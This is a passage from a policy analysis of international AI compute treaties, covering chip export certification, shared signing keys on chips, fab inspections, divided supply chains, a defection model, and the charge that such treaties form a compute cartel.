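That willingness is doubtful. East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, as Belfield observes when discussing a different question, whether allies could build frontier AI without the United States. This dependence would make it very hard for Taiwan to refuse chips to American companies if an international agency found fault with American regulation. An exporter that refused chips to a small importer would usually lose no more than a customer.

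Certification raises a similar problem. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. Even if its staff applied the same tests to every member, a finding against the United States would set the agency against its most powerful member, which is also home to several companies the registry depends on. Importers would therefore have reason to expect unequal enforcement even though the written rules were equal.

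Threatening to withhold chips would put little extra pressure on China, because existing export controls already restrict what it can buy. Belfield argues that his proposal is less antagonistic than the controls because a state could regain access by giving verified assurances. That offer would appeal to China only while it still wants foreign chips badly enough to accept inspection, and the controls encourage it to develop its own.

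Critics of the NPT object that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not, and Belfield expects similar objections to his own plan. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent limits on their access. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world market and are unlikely to disappear. Published standards and a route to certification would be better for importers than discretionary refusals from Washington, but they would be a new restriction compared with an open market. Much of the disagreement about whether the agreement is fair comes from which of these baselines people choose, and critics who call such arrangements a compute cartel generally choose the open market.

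### What importers would receive

Importers' main benefit would be access to chips, but it is an odd one, because the members would be selling them something they had first agreed to withhold. The agency's other work would have to provide the remaining benefits. Belfield proposes giving it the dual mandate of the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as policing it. The AI agency could train specialists, help build computing infrastructure and support projects for public purposes.

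He does not specify amounts, but he cites proposals made before the 2025 AI summit in France for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing in developing countries. If the fund spent all its money on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy about 20,000, a fifth of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Those chips could still run existing models for many hospitals and universities.

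Such help also gives the supplier influence. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye explained that the United States exported civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme partly in the hope of gaining leverage over how recipients used it. A subsidised AI chip that needed regular permission to run would give the supplier more leverage than a reactor did, because the supplier could withhold that permission after delivery.

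Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes a way to keep this benefit while sharing control more widely. Development banks, bilateral agreements or dedicated funds would subsidise chips for public services in poorer countries, and these "governed" chips would carry mechanisms for verifying their use. As evidence of the need, Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions offering GPUs, the processors most commonly used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

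Regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would verify the chips and handle disputes, so that richer states did not do all the checking. Smaller countries would pool their experts in consortia modelled on the organisations that distribute internet addresses. Gomes also wants funding for national institutions able to test AI models and audit the records themselves. He warns that without these arrangements, poorer countries could use the system but would have no part in governing it.

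The rules on the chips would be fairly light at first. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models could run only on verified hardware, and chips would regularly report their compliance. A chip that missed a report would lose some capabilities but not shut down at once. Gomes would require approval from several parties for any serious restriction, published tamper-evident logs of every decision, and rules that expire unless members renew them.

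A subsidy on these terms would still make it harder for a state to leave. A country with 5,000 unrestricted chips and 20,000 governed ones, for example, would lose 80% of its compute if it left and the governed chips stopped. It would still have the 5,000 it started with, but by then its public services might depend on the others. Gomes recommends starting in health, farming advice and education, where the benefits would be most visible, but those are also services whose failure a government could least tolerate. The paper gives no budget or number of chips, so it is hard to judge how many countries would find the offer worth the dependence.

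Other recent proposals differ on who should write the terms. Gomes cites a 2025 plan by Robinson for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would negotiate first and the United Nations would convene an AI agency by 2028. Importers would then join an institution whose main terms the two producers had already settled. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for rules centred on the United Nations, with shared security protocols and help for developing countries to build their own capacity.

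Liao's proposal resembles the NPT's promise of technical exchange much more than its restrictions. He condemned exclusive technology blocs built on "small yards and high fences", an American phrase for tight controls on a few technologies. Belfield praises his own proposed agreement in nearly the same words, because it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips. An importer may care less about how few chips the agreement covers than about needing those chips for advanced AI.

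## Designs meant to bind producers as well

A state can easily leave a hardware-based agreement if it controls the keys to its own chips or can soon replace them. Aarne and Petrie think designers and negotiators can change both conditions, and their report describes five arrangements that could bind a producer more firmly. Shared signatures, components made by rivals and mutual vetoes address control of the keys. Inspection of fabs and deliberately divided supply chains address replacement chips.

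### Shared control of the keys

In the basic version of the scheme, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, controls the rules. The manufacturer writes the approvers' public keys into each chip's guarantee processor during assembly, and the chip then accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. A producer in this group can block tighter rules but cannot loosen the rules for itself.

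Requiring shared signatures can put producers and importers in the same position on the day they leave. In the earlier example, the full producer had 10 million licensed chips and the importer had 500,000. If neither can sign an update alone, both lose the use of all these chips when the current update expires. The producer gains an advantage only later, when it starts making new chips, which shared signatures do not prevent.

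If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the current ones. If one signature were enough, a producer that left could keep extending the old rules on its own chips. It would still face the limits on dangerous training but would lose no compute. An approver could also sign a stricter update in public while secretly extending the looser rules in some of its own data centres. One remedy would be to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not issue two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

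The alternative to approvers is a vote. If an update needed 70 votes out of 100, a state with 31 could block it alone. A state with fewer would have to worry that the others might write a rule to slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block an update alone, which would effectively make them approvers.

Operating licences could work differently from rule updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states might be enough to keep a chip running, so a country's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect importers far more than requiring a licence from every state. Suppose there are three issuers, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing an importer in some dispute. The importer has a 49% chance of losing its chips if it needs all three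 licences, but less than a 1% chance if it needs only one.

But the same setting would not bind a producer that also issues licences, because it could leave the agreement and sign its own licences. To bind such a producer, the chips would have to ignore signatures from their owner's government, and even then a friendly issuer could sign instead. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting importers from abuse and binding the producers that issue licences.

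### Components made by rivals

Shared keys bind a state only if it has no hidden way around them. The state that designs a security processor could leave itself a back door, and other states would find this hard to rule out. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

Aarne and Petrie propose that two blocs that distrust each other each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The part that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, which they could get by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie accept that the duplication would add overhead, and give the example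 of a rise from 5% to 10%. Importers could trust such a device without making any part of it, provided that the two blocs did not collude.

In a cheaper version, each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, so it has a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not use this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licence check and later use it to restrict the other's chips.

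These arrangements strengthen control over existing chips, mainly by making secret evasion harder. They have little effect on a producer that openly leaves the agreement, because it can build new chips without its rival's components.

### Mutual vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also discuss giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing licences. The aim is to preserve the balance of power. A state falling behind could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they would not expect states to carry out the threat regularly. They compare the idea to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A narrower veto, covering only training runs that push the frontier or large new deployments, would do less damage but be harder to build, since the chips would have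 to detect such a run.

Scher and colleagues list similar options for states worried about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters that can shut the clusters off permanently. Important AI infrastructure could also sit in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This last option is unusual because it could give a state without fabs physical leverage over a producer.

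Their draft treaty omits these stronger measures, but it includes a kind of mutual veto that needs no special hardware. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and any run between 10^22 and 10^24 would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Neither country could start a run in that range without the other's consent. An importing state would need consent from both and could not veto the runs of either.

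A veto over compute covers the keys but not the capacity to make replacement chips, so the full producer could still rebuild its former stock in two years. To make the loss last longer, other states would have to restrict its fabs.

### Inspectors in the fabs

Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of the factories that make guarantee processors. Security cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have a representative on site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and batches would go to testing facilities at random. Inspectors would then closely examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this last check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, rising to 95% for 3,000 devices.

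These checks protect the keys by making sure that chips with the mechanism work as promised. A producer preparing to leave is more likely to make chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie rely on the registry and random inspections mentioned earlier to guard against this. Inspectors would look for unregistered AI chips on the production lines and check that each machine was where its owner had declared it to be.

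In the earlier example, the full producer secretly diverted 1 million chips a year for three years and then needed only 1.4 years to recover. If inspectors discovered this after one year and the producer left at once, it would have 1 million spare chips and need 1.8 years, only 0.4 years longer. The other members benefit more from the two years of extra warning.

Some measures would restrict chip production as well as monitor it. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the machines in a guarantee-processor fab to a single chip design, so that any change would need authorisation from the international body. If all AI chip fabs had such locks, a producer that left the agreement would have to defeat them or replace its machines before making other designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to enforce a cap on the number of chips or to check that fabs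 make only authorised designs. It also lists shutting down particular fabs, with satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that they stay shut.

However, the owner of a closed fab could reopen it after leaving the agreement, unless someone had removed or disabled its machines. Production limits can also be reversed. A producer that can make 5 million chips a year but agrees to make only 2 million will have a smaller stockpile when it leaves, but it can then go back to making 5 million.

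### Dividing the supply chain

Aarne and Petrie address replacement capacity most directly in one sentence of a footnote, where they suggest that states could deliberately spread out the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could produce chips independently. They do not explain how this would work, so the following example goes beyond their proposal.

Suppose making an AI chip takes only three steps: printing the logic circuits, making the memory, and packaging the two together. Three blocs could divide the steps as follows.

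| Bloc | Can print logic | Can make memory | Can package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |

Any two blocs can make chips together, but none can make them alone. If A leaves, B and C can continue production, while A has to build a packaging industry. If that took five years, and A could then make 5 million chips a year, it would need seven years instead of two to replace 10 million chips. Giving each step to only one bloc would bind A just as strongly, but B and C would also have to stop production if A left.

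The arrangement fails if two of the three blocs leave together. A bloc could also stockpile parts it cannot make, so inspectors would have to watch the trade in components as well as finished chips. The political difficulty is probably greater, because many governments want more of the chip supply chain at home, and this plan would require the strongest of them to give up some of what they have or promise never to develop the capabilities they lack.

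An importer outside the three blocs would be no less bound than before. It might still prefer this arrangement because no single producer could leave and quickly rebuild.

### Article VI of the draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require an international agency to monitor AI chip production. Under Article VI, monitoring would run from the making of the logic and memory chips through testing, packaging and assembly. The agency would then track each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared facility. A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is a later version of this draft with much of the same text.

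The agency would oversee new chips from the start of production, which would bind producers in a way that licences alone do not. This oversight would also apply to the United States and China as fully as to any other state. The Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, relies on an import ban, which has little effect on a state that makes its own chips.

Article VI also contains the rule, described earlier, that makes chipmaking equipment harder to buy than chips. The notes published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that AI chips last only a few years, but a fab can keep producing them for many. If chips last four years, a state that buys 100,000 of them has none left after that, while a state that buys the equipment to make 100,000 a year can keep 400,000 in service for as long as the fab runs.

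Existing producers therefore have to accept monitoring but may keep their machines, while an importer that wants its own has to persuade the other members that it will not leave. The rule makes the treaty harder to escape, but it also tends to preserve the division between producers and importers.

Both versions of the treaty would also require members to control or ban research into better chip designs and manufacturing methods. Over time, this could keep a producer from improving its chips so much that a few new ones could do the work of many old ones. The version by Scher and colleagues adds the production cap mentioned earlier, which would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

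*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes binding producers first, although they would write the terms. The United States, China and any other states with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and require their own manufacturers to meet standards at least as strict as the American ones. Other states would then join, and export controls would limit the supply of high-end hardware to those that stayed out.

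Factory monitoring has a precedent between great powers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor certain former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the exits continuously, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray them. They could not go inside the plants, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a chip's function is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's. Fab inspectors would therefore need to see considerably more than INF inspectors did.

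Taiwan is a separate problem, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but China would be unlikely to accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it allows IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### How many proposals cover production

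Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories and two include production caps. Seven provide for inspectors where the chips are used.

None of the eight proposals includes both fab inspections and production caps. One, by Miotti and colleagues, has no fab inspections, production caps or production tracking. The two proposals with caps are the only ones with export controls on chipmaking equipment.

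These counts depend on how one classifies each measure. Koopmanschap and Barten list Scher and colleagues' treaty under production tracking but not fab inspections, although its Article VI would require monitoring of production facilities. More than three proposals may therefore send someone to a fab in practice. Tracking alone can show where declared chips went, but it is less useful against a producer that makes chips without declaring them.

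Koopmanschap and Barten think that a combination of chip tracking, transfer controls and fab controls would be technically sufficient today. They argue that members could halt production as a last resort, because only a few facilities make the essential parts. A fab capable of making frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to hide. Secret fabs could become a problem if dangerous AI came to need much less compute, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem first. They deliberately leave out questions of law, commerce and sovereignty, which may matter most when the owner of a fab no longer wants it monitored.

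### When a producer would choose to stay

Good monitoring affects more than the number of chips that a producer can hide. It also affects whether leaving looks worthwhile, which is the subject of the model introduced earlier. Aarne and Petrie write their condition for a stable agreement as:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. As before, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0.

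In their main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the threshold mentioned earlier is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in direct proportion to their amount might put U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10, while one content with its position would put it near 1. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because a race would be more dangerous than the average future and could lead to a great-power war.

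The threshold changes considerably with these assumptions. The figures below follow from the same condition.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Faster detection cannot always deter a state from leaving the agreement. If both sides are equally strong and the other responds at once, the first to leave still has about a 50% chance of winning. Every threshold in the bottom row is below 50%, so a state that valued winning three times as much as the agreement would leave even if the other side noticed immediately. With P(doom) at 10%, immediate detection no longer deters leaving once U(W) passes about 2.2.

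At the other extreme, leaving is unattractive even to a state that is certain to win if the risk of catastrophe, P(doom), is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one third in the main example. Aarne and Petrie give the limit as 1/U(W), or two thirds, but that does not follow from their condition.

They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%. States that do not expect a rival's victory to destroy them are therefore harder to keep in the agreement.

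### Rules or verification

The model also gives a reason to doubt that the strictest hardware would make the most stable agreement between producers. If chips enforce the rules and one state secretly finds a way to unlock its own, its rivals' chips are still locked when it defects, and the rivals may need a long time to catch up. This raises P(W|D), and with it the temptation to defect. If the chips only report what they do, rivals can abandon the limits as soon as they discover the violation. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as verification was enough to control the original danger.

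A verification-based agreement does not stop anyone's chips, and refusing to sell more chips mainly hurts importers. The agreement that Aarne and Petrie consider more stable between major powers would therefore bring back much of the imbalance between producers and importers that shared keys were supposed to reduce.

It would also leave members with large amounts of unrestricted compute. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use it for forbidden training, and the resulting race might be especially dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that knowing this could make states more reluctant to leave.

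### Importers in the model

Both players in the model are major powers or blocs, so it does not include importers. Adding one would not help much. The importer's P(W|D) would be close to zero, and so would the left side of the condition. The model would predict that the importer never leaves the agreement, even one that treated it badly.

The value of the agreement is also 1 for both players, and Aarne and Petrie say this assumes a very equal agreement. They also consider a case where one side starts well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement and U(W) is 1.5. If P(doom) is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, and it will refuse an equal deal. If P(doom) is 20%, racing is worth only 0.96, and it will join. In the first case, the other side could offer concessions that make joining worth more than 1.08.

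In this kind of bargaining, the state with the best alternative to a deal gets the concessions. A leading producer could ask for looser limits or a stronger veto in return for joining. An importer could not credibly threaten to win a race, so it would have to offer something else, such as electricity, money or sites for data centres.

### Who holds a key, and who lets inspectors in

Shared control would help importers most if they held some of it. Aarne and Petrie assume that the approvers would be few and powerful, partly because a larger group would take longer to agree. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. As a group, these states could then block a rule change just as the United States or China could, but each state would have much less power. If 100 importers shared a key and decided by majority, any one of them would need 50 others on its side.

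Approvers can also use their vetoes for extortion. If every update needs every approver's signature, a single approver can threaten to let all the world's chips lock when the current update expires. The threat is most credible from a producer that has already freed its own chips or can soon make new ones. Letting a majority extend the current rules would stop a single approver from doing this, but in a group of three, any two could still make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this kind of leverage, for instance to force fairer sharing of AI's benefits. An importer without a key could lose its compute because of a dispute between approvers.

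One protection would be a baseline that no approver could take away. When the chips' rules expired, they would fall back to a restricted mode that still allowed small computations and perhaps approved models, so hospitals and government offices could keep some services running. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early versions of the hardware, but importers would have the least experience of how approvers behave at that stage.

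Oversight of fabs has a different weakness, because it depends on the producer's continued consent. Scher and Thiergart note that verification needs some participation from the countries under inspection. They add that concentrating compute, for example through export controls, would make verification easier because fewer governments would have to take part. But each of those governments would then matter more, and an agreement would be unlikely to survive if a major producer refused to take part.

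The two versions of the draft treaty differ on how easily a producer could refuse a special inspection. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of 15 members could order a special inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. Ten members would be elected by region, so eight of them could approve an inspection in the United States or China over the objections of all five permanent members. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and special inspections need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own fabs, while an importer could not block one on its territory. The United States and China would each still gather intelligence on the other.

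Both versions would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to hand over or disable its larger AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A producer that complied would lose its existing chips and its ability to replace them, which is more than any of Aarne and Petrie's five arrangements would achieve. But this depends on the producer cooperating in dismantling its own industry after deciding to leave. If it refused and resumed dangerous AI work, the draft would allow other members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Those threats would be much harder to carry out against a nuclear-armed producer than against a small importer.

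## The objection that such a treaty would be a compute cartel

A few states and companies control most of the world's compute, and they would have the most say over any treaty that limited it. Critics therefore suspect that such a treaty would protect these states and companies from competition, and some call it a compute cartel. Versions of this objection come from researchers who map where AI chips are, from the Chinese government, and from people who fear that safety rules help the leading AI companies.

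### The "Compute North" and the "Compute South"

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) listed where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out computing power in October 2023, and sorted countries by the best chips on offer there. Gomes's figure of 30 countries with GPUs comes from this census. The "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 other countries that hosted Nvidia's A100 or H100, which are suited to training AI models. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only the older V100, which is more useful for running finished models. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", where these companies had no such chips for rent.

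Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a country's category affects what its government can regulate. A state in the Compute North could demand an audit before anyone trained a model in a local data centre. A state in the Compute South could control which models run on its territory but would have much less influence over how developers train them. A poor country in the Compute Desert could hardly use compute to regulate AI. An international agreement that relied on compute for enforcement would reproduce these differences.

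*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a second census, covered nine cloud companies and examined how much AI compute each country had on its territory, who owned the data centres and who supplied the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries had some AI compute and 24 had chips suited to training, up from 17 in the first census. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had domestic data centres run by their own companies, although the census left out smaller local providers.

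Neither census measures who can make chips. Taiwan is in the Compute South because the six companies offered only older chips there, even though its factories make most of the world's AI chips. If an agreement used operating licences, it would also matter who holds the signing keys, which the researchers did not ask about.

### Official statements on monopoly

The clearest official statements of the objection come from China. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", as TechCentral reported. In June 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson made a similar point, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). President Xi Jinping said in his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference that AI should not be "a solo performance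 by a single country" and warned against a "new historical injustice".

China has also objected to exclusive membership. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) describes a reported American plan to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative" initiatives. A Chinese spokesperson replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners. The plan would be hard to defend as a safety measure, because joining a second organisation does not make a country's AI more dangerous.

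China is poorly placed to speak for importers, however. It belongs to the Compute North and, with the United States, would control the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Xi promised that over five years developing countries would get 5,000 training places, cooperation centres with six groups of states, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not offer them chips, and Li had acknowledged a year earlier that China itself was short of chips. Xi also wanted AI to remain under human control, so he objects more to who writes the rules than to having rules.

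India is harder to classify. It and China were the only Global South countries in the Compute North. Fortune (2026) lists India among the signatories of Pax Silica, a group launched in late 2025 through which the United States and its partners cooperate on AI supply chains. A large importer may gain more by joining a suppliers' group than by criticising it from outside.

### Protection for the leading AI companies

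Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture a system of central control over compute, and that such a system could be used to suppress academic and open-source research. Some supporters of compute governance share part of this concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the centralisation of power as a risk of poorly designed controls. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, it suggests exempting small-scale AI compute as one safeguard.

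A similar charge reached an American court in September 2026. The four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

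The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also accept that any company may slow down on its own, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down together. Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake in their complaint.

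A treaty would answer much of this complaint, because governments would set the limits. Importers would have less reason to be satisfied than American subscribers, who can vote for the government that regulates American AI companies. A Brazilian hospital has no vote in Washington or Beijing, so a treaty between the United States and China might look to it like a private agreement between suppliers.

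The Chinese government did not welcome the slowdown proposals either. One of them, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising "fear-mongering" and confrontation.

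### What economists mean by a cartel

In economics, a cartel is a group of suppliers who agree to act together instead of competing. They limit output, keep out new entrants, set the terms on which others can buy, and share the gains. A single dominant company is not a cartel, because it does not need anyone's agreement. The members' motives do not settle whether a group is a cartel, since an agreement to produce less can raise prices even if its purpose is safety.

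The usual comparison is with oil exporters. Lehdonvirta told the *New York Times* that countries with compute could gain outsized influence like that of oil producers, ITPro reports. But oil cartels are often unstable, because each member can profit by secretly selling more than its quota. An AI treaty might have less trouble with this, because inspectors looking for chips that a producer was hiding before leaving the treaty would also find chips it was selling above its quota. If the treaty were a cartel, measures that bind producers more firmly would therefore also make it last longer.

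At least three groups could benefit from such a cartel, and they want different things:

- Supplier states would mainly gain political influence and a lead in military and economic uses of AI.
- Chip companies want to sell as many chips as they profitably can. Import bans cost them customers, but limits on new fabs protect them from competitors.
- Leading AI developers buy chips and prefer them cheap. They might still accept higher prices if smaller rivals could not afford to pay them.

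### Four treaty rules and the four tests

| Rule | Limits output? | Keeps out entrants? | Sets terms for others? | Shares gains among members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import certification | Only for uncertified states | Some AI developers, but no chipmakers | Yes | No |
| Production cap | Yes | Only if existing chipmakers get all the quotas | Indirectly, through higher prices | No, though chipmakers may earn more |
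| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Over time | Yes | Yes | No, though existing chipmakers keep the market |
| Rule changes signed only by major powers | Only if they tighten the rules | No | Yes | Only if they favour themselves |

Belfield's certification rule, under which members sell advanced chips only to states with approved AI regulation, clearly meets only one test for a cartel, which is that it sets terms for buyers. Total output need not fall, because suppliers can sell the chips elsewhere, and the rule does not stop a state from building its own fabs. It is closer to a collective boycott than to a cartel. Chip companies would lose some customers, while AI developers in certified states would face fewer competitors.

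A production cap is the closest to what an oil cartel does. Suppose chipmakers sell 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, and a treaty reduces this to 8 million. The new price depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, the new price is:

$30,000 × (8 million / 10 million)^(−1/e)

With e at 0.5, buyers respond weakly and the price rises to about $46,900. Chipmakers sell a fifth fewer chips, but their revenue rises from $300 billion to $375 billion. A developer buying a million chips pays about $17 billion more for them. With e at 2, the price rises only to about $33,500 and revenue falls to $268 billion. So a cap adopted purely for safety could give chipmakers a large windfall without any agreement among them. Governments could tax the windfall and spend the money on compute for importers.

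Limits on chipmaking equipment are the clearest barrier to entrants, since a state that wants its own fabs needs permission from states that already have them. The limits may be partly self-defeating. Ansari cites a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country. China could realistically respond this way, but most importers could not.

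When only major powers can sign rule changes, they set the terms for everyone else, even after a sale. The signatories could restrict a chip that had been running abroad for years, whereas an oil exporter cannot control how a customer uses oil already delivered. If the signatories used this power to reduce the work that chips may do, they would also be limiting output.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines a production cap, limits on equipment, and joint American and Chinese control. Together, these rules meet the tests on output, entrants and terms, so whether the treaty can fairly be called a cartel depends mostly on whether its members would profit from the restrictions.

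### Replies to the charge

Defenders can reply that the concentration critics object to already exists without a treaty. Nvidia has an estimated 88% of the world market for GPUs used in AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*. Control of data centres is also concentrated. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56%.

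Operators from the host country ran only 11% by value. These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for another 36%, but they suggest that a government can pay for local data centres and still depend on a company that answers to Washington.

This reply is true but incomplete, because concentrated sellers can still compete. Nvidia makes money by finding customers, and an importer that the United States refuses can ask a Chinese supplier, even if that supplier has few chips to spare. A treaty between the two countries could cut the importer off from both countries' suppliers. It could also preserve a concentration of compute that would otherwise fade. Gomes considers whether compute will spread as other expensive technologies have, and cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and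 October 2024. He doubts that this helps countries train their own models, because compute for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated.

Another reply is that a treaty could give importing states a right to access that now depends on American discretion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". By April 2026 the administration had relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress was pushing to tighten the controls.

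A right to buy chips would be worth little, though, if the same suppliers decided whether an importer had complied with the rules. Given American unpredictability, Chatham House instead advises middle powers to diversify, so that no single actor controls every layer of their AI systems. A treaty that required every supplier to refuse the same customers would make diversification harder.

Defenders can also point out that some proposals restrict their own members. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China. This alone does not rule out a cartel, because members of an oil cartel also limit their own output to get a higher price. The objection depends on whether members get something back for their restraint. When a state gives up training a more powerful model, its companies lose whatever that model would have earned,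 and the price of their older models does not rise as a direct result. They may recover some of the loss, however, because a halt in training would also protect today's leading models from new competitors.

The Secure Chips Agreement does worse on this point, even though it looks less like a cartel because it caps neither chip production nor the number of fabs. American developers could keep building larger models under the agreed standards while import bans held back some of their foreign competitors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict the market much more tightly, but it would also require the leading states to give up more of what they are trying to keep from others.

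### Remedies that producers could not easily withdraw

Guaranteed supply, equal terms, votes for importers, expiry dates and independent appeal could make a treaty less like a cartel. In their simplest form, all five are written promises that a producer could break with little immediate consequence. Most also have a stronger form that would be difficult to reverse.

**Guaranteed supply.** Suppliers could promise every compliant importer a certain number of chips a year. The promise would be most valuable in a shortage, when suppliers would also be most tempted to serve their own companies first. Disputes over nuclear fuel have raised the same problem. A reserve delivered in advance would be harder to take back than a promise. An importer that replaced a quarter of its 500,000 chips every year would need a one-year reserve of 125,000, which would cost $3.75 billion at $30,000 each. If those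 chips needed operating licences, the supplier would have to deliver long-lasting licences with them, which would weaken the treaty's control over the importer.

Suppliers could agree to apply the same standards and prices to all compliant buyers, including their own companies. They would give up fairly little by doing so, but they could also abandon the agreement very quickly. It also would not help a state that wanted to produce its own chips, because it would only guarantee equal treatment for buyers.

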